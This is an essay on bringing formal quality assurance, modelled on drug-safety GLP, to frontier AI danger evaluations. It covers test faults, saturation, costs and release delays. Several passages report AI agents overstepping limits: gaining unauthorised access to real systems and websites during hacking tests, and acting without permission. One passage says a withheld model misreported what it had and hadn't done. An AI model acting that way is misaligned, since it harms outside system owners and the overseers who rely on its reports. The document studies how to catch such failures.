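FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had faults and then became too easy. When Epoch AI launched the collection's hardest tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall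 of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). About three months after the corrected tier was introduced, Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Neither benchmark measures danger directly, and a developer's private biology tests may be better or worse. But outsiders can look for faults in a public benchmark, while only a few people inside the company may ever read the private tests.

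### Whether formal review would have found the faults

An ordinary GLP audit would probably have missed all of these problems. If a faulty test rejected a correct solution, both the log and the report would include a failure, and the auditor would find that they agreed.

| Fault | Likely effect on a dangerous-ability score | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Test rejects correct solutions | Too low | Experts read a sample of failed answers |
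| Answer key is wrong | Usually too low | A second expert solves the problem independently |
| Model saw the problems in training | Too high | Compare with its score on new, unpublished problems |
| Test is saturated | Stuck near the maximum | Review the test once scores pass a set level |

The first two faults are the most dangerous because they can produce a low score, which looks reassuring. A saturated test is easier to notice. A developer should treat a near-perfect score on a dangerous task as evidence of danger, not as a reason to ignore the test.

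A review of the problems could have taken little time. If 82 of 500 problems are faulty, reading 20 at random gives about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty problem. Reading five of the 138 that models often failed would give a 99% chance. The reader would still have to recognise the fault, which can be difficult when a test is too narrow rather than plainly wrong. Faults remained in SWE-bench Verified even though human reviewers had screened it before its release, so a single review at the start is not enough. Reviewers can learn more once capable models have produced solutions that the tests reject.

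GLP would help only if the protocol required such a review. The quality assurance unit could then confirm that experts had read the sample and that someone had acted on their findings. Without that requirement, formal assurance could well have prolonged the problem, since managers might mistake a signed statement about how the evaluation was conducted for an endorsement of the test.

GLP's archive would make tests easier to correct, though. If a developer has kept every answer, it can regrade old models when someone corrects an answer key, so results stay comparable over time. It would have to rerun the models only on questions that had changed. Good records therefore remove some of the work that discourages evaluators from changing a test.

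### Standardising before the science is settled

In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. But it already used a fairly formal process. Before receiving a model, staff documented, reviewed and approved the planned experiments, including the tasks, scoring and form of the results, and even a draft report. They left the final prompts and settings open because they had to adjust these to find out what each model could do.

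*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, makes a stronger case for starting early. It compiles practices for designing, implementing, running and documenting evaluations of general-purpose AI, including benchmarks and trials with people. RAND calls the field "nascent" and its suggestions preliminary, but also addresses them to developers who must meet the EU's evaluation requirements. Waiting for a mature science would leave those developers without shared practices. However, a preliminary list can become permanent if officials start using it as a checklist.

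The Institute's approach seems the better starting point for GLP-style assurance because it sets the plan in advance but leaves room to adapt the test. A developer can standardise its records and approvals now, but it should expect to replace most of its tests within a year or two. It should not let the quality assurance statement be treated as a certificate of safety.

### Safeguards and their costs

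A developer can make tests easier to change by writing the following rules into its procedures. The costs are illustrative and based on an assumed rate of $250 per staff hour.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each method expires unless someone renews it | $40,000 a year to review ten methods twice | Reviewers renew everything automatically |
| Evaluators run the old and new tests side by side | Nearly double the testing during the overlap | The developer quotes whichever result it prefers |
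| Some evaluators do exploratory work outside GLP | $450,000 a year for one full-time evaluator | Managers ignore the findings or launch work takes up the time |
| High scores trigger a review | Staff time to build a replacement early | Scores jump past the trigger between releases |

The cost estimate for expiry allows eight hours for each review. The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the test, and should read a fresh sample of failed answers and explain in writing why the test still measures the risk. If no replacement is ready on the expiry date, the developer should keep running the old test with a warning in the report, because dropping it would remove the only evidence available, however poor.

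When a developer replaces a test, running both the old and new tests on at least two models keeps the results comparable. Suppose an older model scores 88% on the old test and 22% on the new one, while its successor scores 91% and 47%. The old test shows a gain of only three points because both models are near its maximum, while the new test shows a gain of 25 points. If the developer had switched tests between the two models, it would have seen a fall from 88% to 47% and could not have told whether the successor had improved. The developer should set the threshold for the new test before seeing the successor's result, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit that model.

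Side-by-side testing is cheap for automated question sets but could be unaffordable for a trial with human participants. In that case, evaluators could record the sessions once and score them by both methods. They could also follow CLARITY-BPA and give outside researchers the transcripts without the models' names. The researchers could then look for behaviour that the official scoring misses, without being biased by knowing which model produced it. For biology, the developer would have to share the transcripts only with people cleared to read hazardous material.

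Exploratory work is the most expensive safeguard in the table and probably the most valuable, because it produces new tests. It needs a rule for how its results are used. In the BPA dispute, critics complained that agencies disregarded findings because of how researchers had obtained them. A developer could avoid this by letting an exploratory result justify stronger safeguards, at least temporarily, but never weaker ones. Evaluators would then repeat the test behind any alarming result under a signed protocol. Some alarms will be false, as the early BPA findings that other researchers failed to reproduce may have been, and a false alarm could delay a release until the repeat test is finished.

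The score that triggers a review has to be well below saturation. If one model would answer 97% of questions correctly and the next 99%, evaluators would need about 765 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few specialised tests have that many questions. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months, an average of between six and seven percentage points a month. At that pace, a test with a score of 80% would have less than three months left before saturation, so a trigger at 50% or 60% would be safer for a test that takes months to build.

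A developer that replaces its tests with every release can't see a gradual decline in performance, and could quietly drop the tests on which its models do badly. Developers should keep running a few old tests for several years so they can compare releases, even after they stop using those tests in release decisions. They should also record why they retire each test.

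## Judging whether formal assurance is too slow, with a worked year of releases

GLP-style assurance could be too slow because it takes more staff hours than a developer has, or because it delays a release by days. Hiring more people solves a shortage of hours but does less to shorten the delay. The example below estimates the staff hours and the delay for an imaginary developer.

### A year of staff hours

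The developer releases 12 models a year, close to OpenAI's recent pace, and makes an assumed 188 smaller changes, such as new tools, system prompts and filters. A full set of pivotal evaluations is assumed to contain ten studies. Each study takes 72.15 hours of GLP work, the average from FDA's paperwork estimate. A full-time worker has 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours). The last column triples FDA's hours, in case AI evaluations need far more checking than toxicology studies.

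| What goes through formal assurance | Studies a year | GLP hours | Full-time staff | Staff if the hours triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases only | 120 | 8,658 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Releases, plus two bridging evaluations for each of 40 smaller changes | 200 | 14,430 | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| A full set for every release and every change | 2,000 | 144,300 | 69.4 | 208.1 |

The middle row is closest to the change classes set out earlier, and it leaves 148 changes that need only an entry in the configuration record. At the assumed rate of $250 an hour, it would cost about $3.6 million a year, compared with $2.2 million for releases only and $36 million for a full set every time. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of 1,300 employees for Anthropic in 2025. The seven people needed for the middle row would be about 0.5% of a company that size, and the 69 needed for a full set every time would be about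 5%.

The number of staff needed depends more on which changes the developer evaluates than on how long each study takes. Tripling the hours per study raises the middle row from seven people to 21, while running the full set of studies for every change raises it to 69. The guess that 40 smaller changes need bridging evaluations has a smaller effect. If all 188 needed two each, the total would be 496 studies and about 17 staff.

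The 72 hours are probably too many for a bridging evaluation that adds a short supplement to an existing protocol, and too few for a long hacking evaluation with enormous transcripts. The quality assurance unit accounts for only 16 of the 72 hours, so in the middle row it would need about one and a half people. A working year of 2,080 hours leaves no time for holidays, illness or training. At a more realistic 1,700 hours, the middle row needs eight or nine people instead of seven.

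Yearly averages also understate the staff needed in the weeks before a release. Ten studies take about 720 hours of GLP work. If all of it fell within a three-week evaluation window, it would occupy six people full-time, or 18 if the window lasted one week. A developer that hired four people based on the first row would soon fall behind, unless it wrote its protocols and procedures between releases.

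### One release, day by day

Suppose the ten evaluations run in parallel for ten working days, and evaluators then take three days to draft the reports, which two auditors check. The table compares a developer that finishes each step before starting the next with one that follows the critical-path rule by overlapping quality assurance with other work.

| Step | In sequence (working days) | Overlapped (working days) |
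|---|---|---|
| Check and approve the protocols | 5 | 0, because staff did this before the model arrived |
| Check the model's configuration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Run and grade the evaluations | 10 | 10 |
| Draft the reports | 3 | 3 |
| Audit the reports | 5 | 2 |
| Correct errors | 2 | 1 |
| Collect signatures | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 27 | 17 |
| Added by quality assurance | 14 | 4 |

In the sequential schedule, the two auditors receive all ten reports unchecked, and each report takes eight hours to audit. In the overlapped schedule, the auditors have already checked most transcripts during the evaluations, so each report takes only three more hours. Corrections also take less time because evaluators have already fixed some of the errors. These durations are guesses, and both columns assume that the developer has no other release work while it waits for the audit.

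The sequential schedule's 14 working days are about 20 calendar days, and the overlapped schedule's four are about six. The sequential schedule would therefore take more than half of OpenAI's average gap of 34 days between releases, and about a third of the 57 days between its main models. The overlapped schedule would take about 18% and 11% of those gaps.

A fixed delay doesn't reduce the number of releases. If customers get every model six days late, the developer still releases 12 a year. But with the sequential schedule, evaluators would always receive the next model before they had finished the last one, because 27 working days take about 38 calendar days and this developer has a new model every 30. The overlapped schedule takes about 24 calendar days, which leaves a few days to spare.

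Those few days could easily be lost. Repeating one faulty evaluation might take three working days, raising the added delay from four days to seven. If auditing took three times as long, the same two auditors would add about eight days in the overlapped schedule and 24 in the sequential one.

Running a full set of evaluations for each of the 200 releases and changes would be unworkable on either schedule. A new version would arrive every 1.8 days, so the developer would have about 13 full sets under way at any time. Critics who assume this arrangement are right that formal assurance is too slow.

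### What drug companies objected to

The companies that know GLP best have also complained that it can slow them down. *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* (Brennan, 2017) reports that FDA's 2016 proposal for a stricter rule drew 175 comments, many of them critical. The drug company Celgene opposed extending GLP to tests of whether a drug works, screening tests on cells, and studies to find suitable doses, saying this "does not add value and could slow the regulatory approval process". Bristol-Myers Squibb called the proposal "administratively and operationally burdensome".

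Novartis thought the wording might end non-GLP studies of safety and effectiveness once a drug had left early discovery. It asked whether GLP would now cover dose-finding studies and studies of how a drug causes its effects. It also opposed making the quality assurance unit review every operating procedure that applies to a study, since the unit inspects only certain phases.

These companies had an interest in a lighter rule, and the comments Brennan quotes don't estimate how much time or money the changes would have required. But their complaint about scope was fairly narrow. They objected to formal rules for exploratory work and didn't ask FDA to drop GLP for studies that support an application. Pfizer welcomed the idea of a quality system but criticised many of the details. BIO thought extra duties for sponsors wouldn't improve the quality of studies, but it supported a quality system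 and thought the existing rule already was one.

Their acceptance of the existing rule is only modest evidence that its delays are tolerable, because they had to follow it. Still, they wanted to keep the distinction between pivotal and exploratory work. An AI developer that required a signed protocol for every trial prompt on an early checkpoint would be making the mistake Novartis feared.

### The competition argument

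Every drug company that sells in the United States has to follow the GLP rule, so a company's rivals are delayed too. An AI developer that adopted GLP-style assurance voluntarily would bear the delay alone. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues more generally that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

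Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic gave up the pause commitment but adds that it did not weaken any existing safeguards. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions critics who apply the argument to countries and think that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States.

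Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

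The argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against an audit. Nobody knows how long it would take to develop adequate safeguards for a very dangerous model, so a company that promises to wait for them could lose its position. The length of an audit is fairly predictable. A leading model typically keeps the top score on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a six-day delay would use up 12% of that time and a 20-day delay would use up 41%. A company could reasonably refuse the longer delay on competitive grounds, but better planning elsewhere in the release could make up for the shorter one.

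Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that had little to do with speed: its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards by itself. The change is therefore weak evidence that assurance takes too long.

The policy's change log contains better evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic benefited from having to do fewer assessments, but its explanation is believable, because the people who run a routine evaluation are often the ones who could have been improving it. A developer that fills its evaluators' time with protocols and reports may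 lose more safety than it gains, even if it never misses a release date.

Anthropic describes a second kind of slowness in its announcement. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models increased biological risk, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The delay came from the length of the trial, so removing the quality assurance would hardly have helped. The developer can use such a trial to check whether its quick tests predict what people can really do, but it has to base release decisions on the quick tests.

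Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of one for each model. If it deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it also publishes a discussion of how that model affects the analysis. Its policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The imaginary developer could save work in the same way. Suppose its 12 releases belong to four families, and only the first model in each family needs the full set of studies, while the other eight models need two bridging evaluations each. The number of studies falls from 120 to 56, and the staff from about four to two. This is safe only if the later models in each family resemble the first.

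### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

AI developers choose their own release dates, and in 2026 they postponed or stopped work for much longer than an audit would take.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks |
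| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, in late September | No end date at the time |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped before release |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the delays over the summer. OpenAI used the two-week pause to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It then resumed smaller-scale work but kept some larger runs on hold until it had set stricter security requirements for them. In an August update, OpenAI reported that many other workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would go first.

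In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most useful case, because OpenAI cancelled a planned release. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model, one day before a developer conference where it had launched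 products in the past.

OpenAI kept releasing other models. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and a spokesperson promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Its next main model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new main model than they would have if one had launched in October, roughly three to eight times the six days that overlapped quality assurance would add.

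These cases show that a developer can survive a delay of several weeks, but not that it would accept a shorter delay for every release. Most of the pauses followed security incidents, when politicians and journalists were watching closely, and a company may be much less patient with an auditor when nothing has gone wrong. The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so neither was waiting while the other carried on at full speed, and the competition argument hasn't yet been properly tested.

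OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra based on its ordinary tests, without GLP, which suggests that formal assurance matters less when the results are clearly bad. The audit is more valuable when a model seems to pass, because managers have no reason to look for a mistake in a result they were hoping for.

### What badly run evaluations cost

A developer can also lose weeks to poorly conducted evaluations. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. A misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet.

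Anthropic then paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and its internal ones briefly, and restarted them after adding new safeguards, according to Reuters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused some training. In early August Meta disclosed a similar failure, in which an independent testing company misconfigured a test and a model Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US Rep. Lieu's website.

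GLP-style assurance could plausibly have caught this kind of fault. The protocol would state that the test machines must have no connection to the internet. Before the first run, someone who had not set up the machines would try to reach an outside address from each of them and record the result. This test is important because an inspector who only read the network settings might miss an unlisted connection. The developer should require the same test from outside testing companies, since both Anthropic's and Meta's failures happened in other organisations' environments.

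The overlapped schedule above includes half a day per release for checking the configuration, which could also cover the network test. Over 12 releases, that is six working days a year. If a failure would halt evaluations for three weeks, or 15 working days, the check saves time overall as long as it prevents at least one failure every two and a half years.

Saved time alone can't justify the rest of the quality assurance work. At four working days per release, the overlapped schedule adds 48 days of delay over the year, more than three such halts combined. Avoiding halts offsets some of that delay, but the work is justified only if the developer also values more reliable release decisions and the benefit to outsiders whose systems its models might otherwise damage.

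Checking the environment against the protocol would not find some other failures. In another incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An inspector would have found the environment as the testers intended. The fault would have been in the plan, or in what everyone expected the model to do. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

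### Scarce staff and rivals without the same duty

A large developer could easily pay seven more people but might struggle to find them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few experts combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with skill at bringing out a model's full abilities. If the seven came from an existing team of 30 evaluators, the company would lose nearly a quarter of its testing capacity. It would keep better records but run fewer or weaker tests, which could well be a bad trade.

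The developer can reduce this problem by dividing the work. Tracing a score back to its transcripts takes care and some training, but not expertise in virology. Specialists are needed only for questions such as whether a deviation could have changed the conclusion. A company can also reassign many people to work it considers important enough. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic assigned many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy starting in early April 2026. Few of those engineers would be qualified to judge a biology evaluation, but some could probably check logs, configurations and score calculations.

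Relying on internal audit instead would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues describe "rapid assurance", a form of audit that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's releases and about as long as the gap between its main models. Such an audit suits an emerging problem that affects several models, but it would finish too late to check the report on one of them. Gomez and colleagues also warn that frequent audits take up the time of the audited teams, who have to give interviews, find documents and follow up on findings.

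The depth of checking should depend on how dangerous the model may be. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that a model near one might also need independent tests. In the example, a developer whose model scored far below the threshold in eight of ten evaluations could concentrate its scarce specialists on the other two. It should still audit all ten reports, because a faulty grader could have caused the low scores.

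The problem of rivals is harder for a developer to solve alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers and that countries coordinate their rules, while sparing smaller companies unnecessary work. If every leading developer had to audit its pivotal reports, none would be at much of a disadvantage. Competition is therefore a better argument for a shared requirement than for having no assurance at all. But a national law would not bind a foreign rival, and Anthropic complains that governments have acted slowly.

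Good practice could spread without a law if it were cheap. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's measure that greatly reduces risk, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it doesn't promise to delay a release to do so. A developer that published how many days its audits took and how many errors they found would help its rivals decide whether to copy it. But voluntary commitments are easy to revise. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026, and a developer under pressure could shorten its audits just as quickly.

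### Safety fixes that should not wait

Formal assurance would do harm if it delayed an urgent fix. Suppose testers discover one evening that a certain wording gets a model to write working attack code, and engineers have a stricter filter ready two hours later. If people use the trick 200 times a day, waiting the six calendar days of the overlapped schedule would allow about 1,200 more misuses. The developer should switch on the filter that night and do the paperwork afterwards.

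A developer can still run a quick automated check first. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned a response team to work around the clock on newly discovered ways past the safeguards. OpenAI also repeats earlier attacks to check that its defences still stop them. An automated set of earlier attacks might take an hour or two to run, and would catch a filter that blocked the new attack but let an old one through.

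A developer needs limits on this emergency route, or every late change will become urgent. The following rules would cover most cases:

- The change must take something away, for example by tightening a filter, withdrawing a tool, restricting access or returning to an earlier version that evaluators have tested.
- A named person approves it and records the reason within a day.
- Evaluators check the effects within a week, and the quality assurance unit reviews the record.
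- Management receives a monthly count of emergency changes.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update would have met the first rule, because the company went back to an earlier version. A newly trained version would not meet it, because training that removes one unwanted behaviour can alter others, and nobody would know until evaluators had tested the new version. If the version in use is too dangerous to leave as it is during testing, the developer can restrict it.

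Stricter safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, so someone has to check them afterwards. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity. A hastily tightened filter might prevent a hospital's security staff from investigating an attack. The follow-up evaluation should therefore count blocked legitimate requests as well as blocked attacks.

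### Models in use before release

Some dangers arise long before a model is released. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never intended to release. A developer that audited only its releases would have missed those models, however fast its audits were. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance mostly does not cover the risks of using models inside the company before release.

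Developers have begun to treat internal use as a risk in its own right. On 7 August, almost four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, its policy gives it 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so the company needs to run its own checks before publishing.

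A developer could require a formal evaluation before first giving a model to many of its employees or letting it run code with access to important systems. If the imaginary developer did this for 24 internal versions a year, with two bridging evaluations each, it would add 48 studies and about 3,460 hours. It would need fewer than two more full-time staff, bringing the total in the middle row to eight or nine.

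But the evaluation can itself be a dangerous use of the model. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. So someone has to check the network limits, permissions and monitoring before the evaluation begins. Gomez and colleagues expect these controls to change more slowly than models. For checkpoints that exist for only a few days, inspecting the shared environment regularly is more practical than writing a separate report on each one.
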